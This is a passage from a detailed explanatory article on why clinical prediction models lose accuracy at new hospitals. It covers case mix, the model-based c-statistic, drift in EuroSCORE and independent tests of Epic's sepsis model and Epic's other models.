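| ICH score | Stroke | 27 | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.69–0.94 |

When other researchers tested logistic EuroSCORE, a version of the heart-surgery score, its performance ranged from slightly worse than guessing to excellent. The two arrhythmia scores are closely related, but the older one, CHADS2, had a derivation AUC of 0.82 and the newer one had 0.61. They performed about equally well in other researchers' tests, so the developers' figures were a poor basis for choosing between them.

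Some of this spread is chance. The median validation in the registry had 861 patients and 68 events. In 95% of tests that size, a model with a true AUC of 0.75 would score between about 0.68 and 0.82. A quarter of the validations had 29 events or fewer, so the most extreme results may well come from very small studies. But chance alone would put half of all median-sized tests between about 0.73 and 0.77, and the middle half of the logistic EuroSCORE results ran from 0.67 to 0.80. Most of the remaining variation presumably reflects real differences between hospitals, operations and patients. EuroSCORE's c-statistic varied much less within the single British and Irish register described earlier.

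### Machine-learning models

More flexible models lose a similar amount of discrimination. *External validation of AI-based scoring systems in the ICU* (2025) reviewed 572 studies that used routine hospital records to predict death, sepsis, kidney injury and other kinds of deterioration in intensive care. Only 84 of them (15%) included an external validation, and 82 of those reported an AUC. The AUC was on average 0.037 lower at the new hospital (95% credible interval 0.027 to 0.052). A model that starts at 0.80 would therefore lose 12% of its discrimination above chance, which is close to the median loss for the cardiovascular models.

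The two figures have different baselines, however. The intensive-care reviewers compared external results with internal validation, which should already have removed much of the optimism. Many of the derivation AUCs in the cardiovascular registry are probably apparent performance. A loss of the same size is therefore somewhat more worrying for the intensive-care models. The intensive-care reviewers also used an averaging method that gives little weight to extreme results, and changes ranged from a gain of 0.140 to a loss of 0.391. About half of the models lost more than 0.05.

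The new hospitals were often the same few. Two public American databases, MIMIC and eICU, were the only source of data in 36 of the 84 studies, and all the MIMIC patients come from one hospital. The reviewers searched later citations, up to 2022, for separate validation papers and found none, so the developers probably ran most of the 84 tests themselves.

A small fall in AUC can also hide a more serious failure. The reviewers cite a 2019 competition run by PhysioNet, a project that shares medical data, in which teams built models to predict sepsis. At a hospital that had supplied no training data, the AUCs fell only mildly. The organisers also used a score that rewarded warnings given between 12 hours before the onset of sepsis and 3 hours after it. On that score, the models did worse at the new hospital than if they had given no warnings.

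*External Validation of Deep Learning Algorithms for Radiologic Diagnosis* (Yu, Mohajer and Eng, 2022) reviewed 83 studies covering 86 algorithms. More than 80% of the algorithms did worse on external images, and 24% did substantially worse (Ridley, *How generalizable are radiology AI algorithms?*, AuntMinnie). The studies used different performance measures for different diseases and types of scan, so Yu and colleagues could not calculate a pooled estimate of the fall in performance. They advise caution about algorithms that did better on external images, because data leakage or an unrepresentative set of images could explain the improvement.

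*Deep learning in image-based breast and cervical cancer detection* (2022) reports a pooled AUC of 0.93 for 15 studies that tested algorithms on data from the original sample and 0.90 for eight that used external data. Sensitivity, the share of cancers the algorithms caught, was 89% in the first group and 83% in the second, while specificity hardly differed. But the two groups contain different studies, so the gap, like the change between medians, could partly reflect which algorithms were tested externally.

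### Which models get tested?

The averages above leave out models that nobody tested. For *External validation, impact assessment and clinical utilization of clinical prediction models*, Arshi, Cowley and colleagues (2025) drew a random sample of 109 papers published between 1995 and 2020. Each presented a regression model, and the sample covered all fields of medicine. Later papers externally validated models from 18 of the 109 (17%), and the estimated probability of this happening within ten years was 16%. Another seven had an external validation only in the original paper. Arshi and colleagues contrast this 16% with 38% over ten years in an earlier sample by Siontis and colleagues, who selected their models rather than drawing them at random. These rates may be somewhat too low, because citation searches miss papers. Earlier studies found that citation searches in the databases Arshi and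 colleagues used catch only 20% to 54% of relevant papers.

In the Tufts registry, the tested models came from larger datasets than the untested ones (a median of 198 events against 144) and more often drew on patients from several centres (68% against 54%). The reported AUCs were almost the same, at 0.78 and 0.77. Since small datasets produce more optimistic estimates, the untested models would probably lose more performance if others tested them. The intensive-care reviewers also expect tested models in their field to lose less than untested ones would, because a team that plans an external test has a reason to build a model that will pass it.

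Other kinds of selection could exaggerate the average fall. Researchers who propose a new model often test an old one beside it, and a poor result for the old model helps their case. Famous models also get tested repeatedly, sometimes on patients quite unlike the original ones. The ten most validated models in the Tufts registry account for 519 of the 2,030 validations, about a quarter. On balance, the average loss of 11% is more likely to be too small than too large for a typical untested model, but this is a judgement, because nobody in these reviews tested a random sample of untested models. The Tufts group came closest in its work on trial data, where it chose models according to whether a trial had recorded the necessary predictors. However, the narrow range of patients in trials makes the losses it found hard to apply to ordinary hospitals.

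A model's chances of being tested may depend more on whether outsiders can use it than on its quality. Arshi and colleagues found that models were about four times as likely to be validated if the paper presented them in a usable form, such as a formula or a points score (hazard ratio 4.25, 95% confidence interval 1.60 to 11.2). Sample size made no clear difference. The estimate is rough because it is based on only 18 validated papers.

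Doctors use some untested models, so the low rate of testing matters even if models nobody wants can safely go untested. The title of one letter responding to Siontis and colleagues expressed roughly that view: validation "is only needed when prediction models are worth it". Arshi and colleagues surveyed the developers of their 109 models and received answers about 34. Seventeen of those were or had been in clinical use, at a median of five sites, and only four of the 17 had an external validation published after the original paper. Developers whose models were in use may have been more likely to reply, so half is probably too high an estimate of how many models reach patients, but that bias would not explain why so few of the models in use had been tested.

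## How much of the fall is due to different patients?

In the first large study to separate the causes, about half of the fall in discrimination came from case mix, the distribution of patient characteristics and disease severity. The study tested cardiovascular models on patients in clinical trials, who tend to resemble one another, so the share may well be smaller in ordinary hospitals. A difference in case mix can make a score rank patients less well at a new hospital even if every weight in the score is correct.

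### Why a correct model can rank patients less well

In the invented pneumonia score, each year of age adds 0.05 to the log-odds of death. At a hospital that admits adults of all ages, differences in age alone give many patients very different predicted risks. At a hospital that admits mainly people in their eighties, most patients get similar predicted risks, and luck plays a larger part in which of them die. The weight for age is just as accurate there, but the patients differ less in age.

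The size of the loss follows from a short formula. Statisticians call the log-odds that a model gives a patient the linear predictor. Suppose it has a normal distribution with standard deviation s among patients who have the event, and another with the same standard deviation among those who don't. If the model is calibrated, then

c = Φ(s / √2)

where Φ is the normal distribution function, the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. With an s of 1.2, c is about 0.80. With an s of 0.8, it is about 0.71.

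Austin and Steyerberg (2012), in *Interpreting the concordance statistic of a logistic regression model*, derive the formula from the gap between the mean linear predictors of patients with and without the event. If the linear predictor is normally distributed in both groups with the same standard deviation s, each extra unit raises the true log-odds of the event by the gap divided by s². In a calibrated model that rise must be 1, so the gap equals s². If one patient is picked at random from each group, the difference between their linear predictors has a mean of s² and a standard deviation of s√2, so the patient with the event has the higher value with probability Φ(s² / s√2), which is Φ(s / √2).

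Two fairly ordinary hospitals could differ this much. Suppose that at both, 30% of pneumonia patients are confused, 40% are breathing fast, and neither sign is related to age or to the other. If the standard deviation of age is 20 years at the first hospital and 10 years at the second, the standard deviation of the linear predictor is about 1.2 at the first and about 0.8 at the second. The c-statistic should therefore be nearly 0.1 lower at the second hospital, even if the score is equally accurate at both.

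The formula also works reasonably well when its assumptions hold only roughly. Austin and Steyerberg applied it to 9,298 heart-attack patients in Ontario. For a model with more than 30 predictors, the formula gave a c-statistic of 0.855, and the observed value was 0.853. The error was larger for age alone, where the formula gave 0.790 and the observed value was 0.759, probably because age was further from a normal distribution.

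### How alike are the two groups?

As Riley and colleagues point out, most external validations use whatever data are convenient, so a reader can't assume that the "external" patients are very different from the original ones, or very similar. In *A new framework to enhance the interpretation of external validation studies* (2015), Debray, Vergouwe and colleagues propose measuring how much the two groups differ before interpreting the validation result.

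The first step is to fit a membership model, a regression that uses the predictors and the outcome to predict which of the two samples a patient belongs to. If its c-statistic is close to 0.5, the samples are practically indistinguishable. The analyst also compares the mean and standard deviation of the prediction model's linear predictor in the two samples. The second step is the usual check of the prediction model's discrimination and calibration. The third step is to interpret the result. Good performance in near-identical patients shows that the prediction model is reproducible, which internal validation can also show, while good performance in clearly different patients is evidence that it is transportable to other settings.

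Debray and colleagues tried this on a model for diagnosing deep vein thrombosis (a blood clot in the leg) from seven patient characteristics and a blood test.

| Sample | Patients | Had a clot | Membership c | Model's c | Actual odds of a clot relative to predicted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Development, primary care | 1,295 | 22% | – | 0.79 | 1.0 |
| Validation 1, primary care | 791 | 16% | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.6 |
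| Validation 2, primary care | 1,028 | 13% | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.95 |
| Validation 3, hospital care | 1,756 | 23% | 0.68 | 0.85 | 1.9 |

The model's c-statistic was lowest in the first validation and highest in the third. The patients in the first validation were almost the same as the original ones, so it shows little about how the model would perform in different patients. The other two samples had a wider spread of predicted risks, and c rose as the formula would suggest. But calibration was worst in the third validation, where the odds of a clot were nearly twice as high as predicted. Debray and colleagues suspect that the model lacks predictors that matter among hospital patients.

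The membership model needs patient-level records from the development sample, and outside researchers often can't get them. Debray and colleagues therefore ask developers to publish the mean and standard deviation of the linear predictor. Those two numbers are enough to compare spread.

### The model-based c-statistic

A more direct approach is to calculate the c-statistic that a model should achieve in the new patients if all its predicted risks are right. The six pneumonia patients in the earlier example, A to F, had predicted risks of 35%, 25%, 13%, 8%, 3% and 2%. The chance that A dies and F survives is 0.35 × 0.98, or 34%. The chance of the reverse is 0.02 × 0.65, or 1.3%. Over all 15 pairs, these chances add up to 3.07 for the right order and 0.71 for the wrong order, so the expected c-statistic is 3.07/3.78, or 0.81. If the hospital had only patients like B, C and D, whose risks run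 from 8% to 25%, the expected c-statistic would be 0.71.

This expected value is called the model-based c-statistic. *A new concordance measure for risk prediction models in external validation settings* (van Klaveren, Gönen and colleagues, 2016) gives equations for it that also cover models of survival time. Analysts can get nearly the same answer by drawing a simulated outcome for each patient from the predicted risk, calculating c, and averaging over many repetitions. Neither method uses the patients' real outcomes, so the result doesn't fall if the model ranks those patients badly.

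The difference between the development c-statistic and the model-based one is the part of the fall due to case mix. The rest, the difference between the model-based and observed c-statistics, is due to predictions that don't fit the new patients. This second part includes most of the optimism, because an overfitted model also spreads its predictions too widely in new patients, which inflates the model-based c-statistic as well as the development one.

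In *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016) used one study to build a model predicting death within six months of a brain injury, then tested it in 14 others. Four of the 14 show that a c-statistic can arise for different reasons.

| Study | Standard deviation of linear predictor | Model-based c | Observed c |
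|---|---|---|---|
| Development study | 0.80 | – | 0.71 |
| SLIN | 0.71 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| TCDB | 1.25 | 0.80 | 0.82 |
| HIT I | 1.12 | 0.77 | 0.72 |
| HIT II | 1.10 | 0.77 | 0.69 |

In SLIN, the model's c-statistic fell by 0.03, about two thirds of it because the patients were more alike. The observed c-statistic in HIT II was almost the same as in SLIN, but the HIT II patients were more varied than the original ones, so the model should have done much better. HIT I is the easiest to misread, because the c-statistic hardly changed and the validation looks successful, yet the model fell 0.05 short of what it should have achieved there. Nieboer and colleagues simulated the same effect by making the patients more varied and the predictor's effect a third weaker. The c-statistic was 0.92 in both the original and the new patients, while the model-based figure for the new patients was 0.96.

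### About half of the fall in the cardiovascular tests

Gulati, Upshaw and colleagues (2022) applied the model-based c-statistic to the Tufts group's 158 validations on clinical-trial data, which by their count covered 104 models, in *Generalizability of Cardiovascular Disease Clinical Prediction Models*. The median c-statistic was 0.76 at development and 0.64 in the trials. The median model-based c-statistic was 0.68, so the c-statistic would be expected to fall considerably even if every predicted risk had been correct.

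The best available estimate is that case mix explains about half of this fall, though published accounts disagree. That estimate comes from Gulati and colleagues. The medians give a share of two thirds (0.08 of the 0.12), but the two figures needn't match, because only 111 of the 158 tests had a development c-statistic, while the model-based median covers all of them. Van Calster and colleagues, citing the same three medians, attribute about one third to more homogeneous patients. They appear to have swapped the two parts, since they treat 0.68 as the models' actual performance after an adjustment for case mix. By the original paper's definition, case mix does not explain the step from 0.68 to 0.64.

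Case mix explained about two thirds of a fairly small loss when the trial's patients closely resembled the developers' patients, and about half of a larger loss when there were clinically important differences. For acute coronary syndrome, the median fell from 0.76 to 0.70 and the model-based figure was 0.71, so these models ranked patients almost as well as could be expected.

Case mix mattered much less when both groups of patients came from the same trial. Van Klaveren, Steyerberg and colleagues (*The calibrated model-based concordance improved assessment of discriminative ability in patient clusters*, 2019) built a brain-injury model on 1,716 patients in European centres and tested it on 3,135 patients elsewhere. The expected c-statistic was 0.85 in Europe and 0.83 in the other centres. After they adjusted the predictions to fit the outcomes in the other centres, the c-statistic there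 was 0.78. Case mix therefore accounts for 0.02 of the 0.07 fall. Nobody has made this calculation for the published validations that Wessler and colleagues reviewed, where the typical loss was much smaller than in the trials.

### Harmful decisions and the effect of updating

Case mix can't explain poor calibration so easily. The median calibration slope in the trials was 0.64, which means the predictions were much too extreme. To see how this would affect decisions, Gulati and colleagues counted the harmful models, defined as those with a lower net benefit than the better of two defaults, treating everybody or treating nobody. They then updated each model in three increasingly thorough ways and counted again.

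| Version of the model | Harmful at half the event rate | Harmful at the event rate | Harmful at twice the event rate | Harmful anywhere in that range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| As published | 72 of 132 | 10 | 58 | 120 |
| Average risk corrected | 64 | 0 | 53 | 97 |
| Average risk and slope corrected | 25 | 0 | 26 | 70 |
| All weights re-estimated | 23 | 0 | 29 | 63 |

The last column is a strict test, because a model fails if it is harmful at even one threshold, and 91% of the published models failed. Results depended heavily on the threshold. If the threshold is close to the average risk, the right decision for a typical patient is unclear, and even a rough score can help. If doctors would treat anyone with at least half the average risk, treating everyone is already a good policy, and a model can improve on it only by identifying the few patients who can safely go untreated. This requires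 accurate predictions at the low end, where a model with a slope of 0.64 tends to underestimate risk. A c-statistic above 0.7 gave only limited protection, since 17 of the 26 models that scored this high were still harmful at some threshold in the range.

Correcting the average risk and the slope removed much of the harm, and re-estimating every weight added little. These gains are probably somewhat overstated, because Gulati and colleagues updated the models on the same trial patients they used to judge them. But *Development of risk models of incident hypertension using machine learning* also suggests that a simple correction can make a poorly calibrated model useful. In that study, an existing Framingham model for high blood pressure ranked people about as well as newly built models did, but it overestimated risk so much that its net benefit was negative at higher thresholds. A simple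 recalibration brought its net benefit close to that of the best new model.

### Should discrimination change, or calibration?

According to *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2024), a pure change of case mix should affect only one of these. Which one depends on whether the predictors cause the outcome or result from it.

In prognosis, the predictors are often causes. Age and cholesterol contribute to later heart attacks. A specialist clinic may see older patients with higher cholesterol than a general practice, but two people with the same values should have the same risk in either place. A well-calibrated model therefore stays well calibrated, but its c-statistic changes with the spread of risks. In diagnosis, the predictors are often effects, as when a heart attack causes chest pain. Suppose heart attacks are more common at the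 clinic but produce the same symptoms. The c-statistic compares people with and without the disease, so it doesn't depend on how many there are of each. But the same chest pain indicates a heart attack more often at the clinic, so a model developed in general practice predicts risks that are too low.

Van Amsterdam tested half of this theory on the Tufts registry. As predicted, the change in AUC varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, with about eight times the variance (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the 1,170 validations were of diagnostic models, and the registry had no usable calibration figures to test the other half.

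Real diagnostic models don't follow the rule exactly. Van Calster and colleagues describe a study of ovarian tumour models at 17 centres. At specialist cancer centres, 26% of patients had a malignant tumour, compared with 10% elsewhere. The models' c-statistics ranged from 0.90 to 0.95 at the cancer centres and from 0.85 to 0.93 at the others, though under the rule each model should have had the same c-statistic at both. The thrombosis model's c-statistic also changed from sample to sample. One reason is that many diagnostic models include causes of the disease, such as age, as well as symptoms. Another is that disease may be more advanced in some places than in others, which makes it easier to recognise.

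For prognostic models, the theory is more useful as a warning sign. If only the c-statistic has fallen, different patients may be enough to explain it. If a previously well-calibrated model now predicts the wrong risks, something else has probably changed too.

### Other kinds of dataset shift

Dataset shift is any difference between the data a model was built on and the data it is used on, and case mix is only one kind. The event may also be rarer at the new hospital for reasons the predictors don't capture. *External validation and updating of NTCP models for radiation pneumonitis* describes a model for lung inflammation after radiotherapy whose AUC was 0.708 in the original patients and 0.718 in 100 new ones. The calibration slope was also close to 1, but the actual odds of inflammation were about a third of those predicted. The AUC is very uncertain with 25 events, but such a large error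 in average risk is unlikely to be due to chance.

Measurements can also differ. In one study that Van Calster and colleagues cite, the share of women recorded as using hormone therapy ranged from roughly 0% to 20% depending on the clinician, partly because clinicians disagreed about what counted. Image models can pick up differences that nobody meant to record. Badgeley, Zech and colleagues trained a neural network on 17,587 hip X-rays for *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables* (2019). On other X-rays from the same collection, its c-statistic for fractures was 0.78. The c-statistic fell to 0.67 when they selected test images so that patients with and without fractures were alike in age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls. It fell to 0.52, about the same as guessing, when they also matched the scanner, the urgency of the order and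 other hospital variables.

The network had apparently learned which kinds of patients and scanners were associated with fractures, and very little about broken bones. Badgeley and colleagues didn't test it at another hospital, but it would probably fail at one where the emergency department used a different scanner. The problem isn't universal, since a second fracture model kept an AUC of 0.99 after similar matching, although fewer variables were available to match on.

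In other cases, the measurements are the same but the predictors relate differently to the outcome. This is a likely explanation for the result in HIT II, the brain-injury study where the model's c-statistic was 0.69 instead of the expected 0.77. Nieboer and colleagues re-estimated the weights for age, movement and pupil reactions on that study's own patients, and the c-statistic rose only to 0.73. These patients were varied enough that they should have been easier to rank than the original ones, so the three predictors were probably less strongly related to death there, and no choice of weights could fully make up for that.

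### Drift in EuroSCORE

All of these things can also change over time at a single hospital. The best-documented case of such drift is EuroSCORE, the heart-surgery score. In the British and Irish register described earlier, the average predicted risk rose between 2001 and 2011 while the death rate fell. The number of actual deaths for every 100 predicted fell from 73 to 37 over that period, but the c-statistic did not reveal the change.

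Predicted risk correctly rose because the case mix changed. Patients were older on average, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. These changes don't explain the fall in deaths, which was most likely due to better care. Advances in anaesthesia, surgery and aftercare lowered the risk for patients with the same characteristics, and may also have made surgeons willing to operate on sicker people. *Cardiac surgery in older patients* reports the same divergence within a single age group in a national series from 2002 to 2016. Among patients aged 70 to 79, the average EuroSCORE rose from 7.9% to 10.6%, while deaths in hospital fell from 5.1% to 3.0%.

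EuroSCORE II replaced the original EuroSCORE in 2011. *Prospective validation of the EuroSCORE II risk model* compared the two in 2,296 patients at a Dutch hospital, where 2.4% died. The median predicted risk was 10.7% with the old logistic score and 1.6% with the new one. The average predicted risk should match the death rate, and a few very sick patients raise the average well above the median. The comparison therefore doesn't establish the paper's conclusion that EuroSCORE II underestimates deaths. For the same reason, the old score overestimates deaths by even more than the difference between its median and the death rate.

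### Predictions that undo themselves

A useful prognostic score can cause its own drift by changing how patients are treated. Suppose the invented hospital uses the score to move 1,000 pneumonia patients with a 12% predicted risk of death to the ward with closer monitoring, and the monitoring prevents a third of the deaths. The score predicted 120 deaths and 80 occur, so it appears to overestimate risk by half. It may also appear to rank patients less well, because monitoring has brought the risk of these patients closer to that of patients on ordinary wards.

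Updating the model would then be a mistake. Recalibrating it to the new outcomes would put such patients' predicted risk at 8%, below the hospital's 10% threshold. The next patients like them would therefore stay on an ordinary ward, where their risk is still 12%. Van Calster and colleagues point out that nobody can tell from the records what is happening, because nobody observes how the monitored patients would have done without the extra care.

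## What happened when hospitals tested Epic's sepsis model?

Epic Systems, one of the largest American suppliers of electronic health records, reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83 for the first version of its sepsis model. Researchers at the University of Michigan tested it on their own hospital's patients and got 0.63. Much of the gap seems to come from how each group defined sepsis and which of the model's predictions it included.

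Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which organs start to fail. Early antibiotics and fluids save lives, but doctors often can't recognize sepsis while it is developing. Epic built its model on about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015. The model is a penalised logistic regression, a weighted sum like the invented pneumonia score but with built-in shrinkage. It recalculates a score from 0 to 100 about every 15 minutes and alerts staff when the score reaches the hospital's chosen threshold. Epic released it in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it.

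### The Michigan test

*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested Epic's sepsis model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of the stays (7%). The model's AUC was 0.63 (95% confidence interval 0.62 to 0.64). It had lost 50% of its discrimination above chance if its original AUC was 0.76, and 61% if it was 0.83. The median loss for the cardiovascular models in the Tufts registry was 11%.

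At a threshold of 6, within Epic's recommended range, the model flagged 6,971 stays (18%). Only 843 of these (12%) involved sepsis, and they made up 33% of all sepsis cases. Doctors would have to assess about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis. According to Healthcare Innovation, a trade magazine, if doctors reassessed patients at every high score, they would need 109 assessments to find one case of sepsis in the next four hours.

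The alerts would also have added little to what doctors were already doing. The model caught only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received timely antibiotics. Of the 1,709 patients with sepsis it missed, 60% had received timely antibiotics.

### Who had sepsis?

Epic had counted patients as having sepsis if the hospital billed for it. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, Michigan researcher Karandeep Singh objects that billing differs between hospitals and even between services in one hospital. The Michigan team required clinical evidence. Patients had to either meet the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) surveillance criteria or have a diagnosis code plus two signs of inflammation and one sign of organ dysfunction within six hours.

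The model's measured performance can vary considerably with the definition of sepsis. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, later tested version 2 on 198,494 encounters from 2024 at the Mass General Brigham hospitals and scored the same predictions against three clinical definitions. The AUC was 0.85 with the CDC's definition, 0.89 with Sepsis-3, which most researchers use, and 0.94 with one based on Medicare's quality rules. That 0.09 spread is about twice the usual fall in AUC when a model moves to new patients.

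The definitions differ on both who has sepsis and when it begins. The median onset was 1.7 hours after arrival under the CDC's definition and 5.8 hours under Medicare's, so more patient data could reach the model before the Medicare onset.

### Predictions made after doctors had acted

Timing probably mattered more than billing codes. Suppose a doctor suspects sepsis at noon and orders antibiotics. Version 1 uses antibiotics as a predictor, so its score rises at 12:15. The patient meets the formal criteria for sepsis at 13:00. An evaluation that counts every score before 13:00 credits the model with a 45-minute warning, although the doctor had already ordered antibiotics when the score rose. This is a form of leakage, because the predictor reflects the doctor's suspicion.

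Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, measured how much this matters for version 1 at the same Michigan hospital. They used 77,582 stays from October 2018 to December 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. They varied only the choice of scores, keeping the model, the patients and the definition of sepsis the same.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
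|---|---|---|---|
| All scores until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Scores before the patient met the sepsis criteria | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Scores before the first order suggesting treatment | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

In 85% of the sepsis cases, clinicians had ordered antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. When Kamran and colleagues dropped all scores after the first such order, the model ranked patients no better than chance.

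Part of that last fall occurs because the record holds less information early in a stay. Kamran and colleagues therefore built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without data on doctors' orders. Its AUC also fell, by 0.09, from 0.60 to 0.51. The AUC of Epic's model fell by 0.15, from 0.62 to 0.47, so reliance on doctors' orders may account for the difference of 0.06, which is somewhat less than half of the fall.

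### Which score represents a patient?

When a model produces a new score every few minutes, researchers usually use each patient's highest score, so the result depends on how long they watch each patient. In Kamran and colleagues' data, the model produced a score every 20 minutes. The typical patient without sepsis stayed 86 hours, long enough for about 258 scores. The typical patient with sepsis met the sepsis criteria after five hours, or about 15 scores. The highest of 258 scores tends to be higher than the highest of 15, even if the patients are equally ill. If the researchers used the whole stay for patients without sepsis, as seems likely, the 0.62 is probably too low. The 0.87 is probably too high because patients with sepsis stayed a median of 268 hours and so had more scores than patients without it.

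The highest-score method also overstates a model's accuracy when most patients without sepsis go home quickly. Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), in *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, tested version 2 on 31,951 encounters at three hospitals in the Boston area in autumn 2024. Their data included emergency department visits, and patients without sepsis stayed a median of 4.7 hours. For patients with sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before onset, so false alarms earlier in the stay did not count. This method gave an AUC of 0.86.

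They then checked the same stays hour by hour to see whether sepsis followed within eight hours of each prediction. The average AUC fell to 0.62, and the number of false alerts for each true one rose from 6 to 24. Many hospitals mute alerts for eight hours after each one to spare their staff repeated alerts, which means an early false alert could silence a later correct one. When they also applied this muting, the AUC was 0.53.

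The hourly figure is closer to what a nurse experiences, while the per-patient figure suits a hospital that uses the model to put patients on a watch list. The two figures aren't comparable, so an AUC for such a model means little unless the time window is reported with it.

### Different patients

Differences between Michigan's patients and Epic's, including the several years that separated the two groups, are unlikely to explain most of the gap. When every score was counted, version 1 had an AUC of 0.87 at Michigan, above the top of Epic's range, so it could distinguish Michigan's sepsis patients from the others well once doctors had begun treatment. Overfitting is also an unlikely explanation, because the model was penalised and built on 405,000 encounters. The exact contribution of each cause is unknown, because Epic restricts its technical documentation to customers and public accounts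 don't fully describe which scores Epic counted.

Differences in patients help explain why Epic's sepsis model performs better at some hospitals than at others. University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a 2023 study by Lyons and colleagues of more than 800,000 encounters at nine hospitals. Version 1 of the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and other chronic illnesses were more common. Lyons and colleagues later gave each hospital's figures to Patel, Crusco and colleagues (2026) for *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support*. The AUC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72, below Epic's range at all nine hospitals. It was 0.54 and 0.56 at the two hospitals where 12% of patients had sepsis, and 0.72 at the two with the lowest rates, 4.0% and 4.8%.

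The AUC was likely lower at hospitals with more sepsis because those hospitals also have many other very sick patients, who look much like the ones with sepsis. A higher rate of sepsis doesn't lower the AUC by itself.

### Epic's reply

Epic disputed the 2021 findings. In a statement quoted in Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, the company called the Michigan set-up hypothetical and said that hospitals need to tune the model before using it. It argued that the threshold of 6 would suit a rapid response team that wants to check many patients, and that ward doctors and nurses would need a higher one.

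This is a fair point about the number of false alarms, but it doesn't affect the AUC, which covers all possible thresholds. A higher threshold would also have caught fewer than the 33% of cases that the model found at a threshold of 6, and it would have raised alerts later. In another independent study, reported by EHRIntelligence, clinicians first acted on a suspected infection a median of 68 to 145 minutes before the score reached thresholds of 8 to 10.

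Epic also argued that the model is meant to find patients whom doctors would otherwise miss, and that at Michigan it would probably have found 183 of them. That is a real benefit if it holds up in practice, though the model would have flagged about 38 patients for each one found (6,971/183). Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina, where use of the system was associated with a 4% reduction in deaths among sepsis patients. The association could have other causes, such as better sepsis care in general. Still, the Michigan study measured accuracy, so it can't rule out a benefit to patients.

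Singh said Epic's analysis was not mistaken, but "we differ in our definition of the onset and timing of sepsis". In his view, a definition based on billing codes alone is imprecise and not the one that matters to hospitals or patients. Both AUCs can therefore be correct, but the Michigan figure is closer to what a hospital needs to know, and Kamran and colleagues' figure for predictions before treatment is closer still.

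### The revised model

Epic released version 2 in 2022. It replaces the regression with gradient-boosted trees, which add up many small decision trees, each built to correct the errors of the earlier ones. Epic trained it on the Sepsis-3 definition instead of billing codes, and hospitals can retrain it on their own records. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 health care organisations using version 2, with 731 hospitals between them. More than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

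*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested version 2 on 227,091 encounters at four health systems between August 2023 and March 2025. This time the independent results matched those from Epic, which had reported AUCs of 0.83 to 0.86 from three sites.

| Health system | AUC before sepsis onset | AUC before clinicians acted | Score needed to catch 60% of cases | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
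|---|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan | 0.82 | 0.80 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 0.82 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory, Atlanta | 0.90 | 0.89 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth, Cleveland | 0.92 | 0.90 | 35 | 20% |

The new version is clearly better than version 1, which ran silently on the same patients and had AUCs between 0.65 and 0.84. The new version also depends much less on doctors having acted first. Dutta and colleagues likewise found no drop in AUC under Sepsis-3 when they kept only predictions made before orders for blood cultures or intravenous antibiotics, though the AUC fell from 0.89 to 0.75 when they kept only those made before the first lactate test.

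However, the four health systems gave version 2 an easier test than version 1 faced in 2021. Each had first tuned the model on its own past patients, so their tests were closer to temporal validation than to validation in a new place. Tuning can't fully explain the result, because Tuttle and colleagues used the untuned model and still got 0.86 per patient.

The mix of patients may matter more. The newer studies include people who visited the emergency department and went home, most of whom are easy to tell apart from patients with sepsis. These visits made up 68% of encounters at Mass General Brigham. Among patients admitted from the emergency department there, the AUC was 0.75 instead of 0.89. The wider range of patients may also be why version 1 did better in these data than in 2021.

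Wong, Currey and colleagues also had to leave out between 10% and 30% of sepsis cases, depending on the site, because version 2 gives no reliable score in the first hour without a blood count. The alerts were live, so they could affect which patients counted as having sepsis. Sepsis-3 requires a culture and antibiotics, and an alert that prompts a doctor to order both can help make its own prediction correct. The rate of sepsis didn't change after hospitals adopted the new model, which suggests this effect was small.

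False alarms are still a problem, since staff would have to deal with 21 to 35 alerts to find one case of sepsis in the next 12 hours. The score needed to catch 60% of cases ranged from 14 to 37 across hospitals, so a hospital that copied another's threshold could miss far more cases than it expected.

### Epic's other models

The sepsis model became famous because the gap was so large, so it is a poor guide to the typical gap. Patel and colleagues pooled the independent tests, published between 2018 and August 2025, of five Epic models. The last column below shows the loss calculated from their figures, using the same measure as before.

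| Epic model | AUC reported by Epic | Pooled AUC in independent tests | Loss of discrimination above chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.80 | 0.79 | 3% |
| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 | 13% |
| Death within a year or less | 0.89 | 0.76 | 33% |
| Sepsis, version 1 | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 | 42–55% |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 | 56% |

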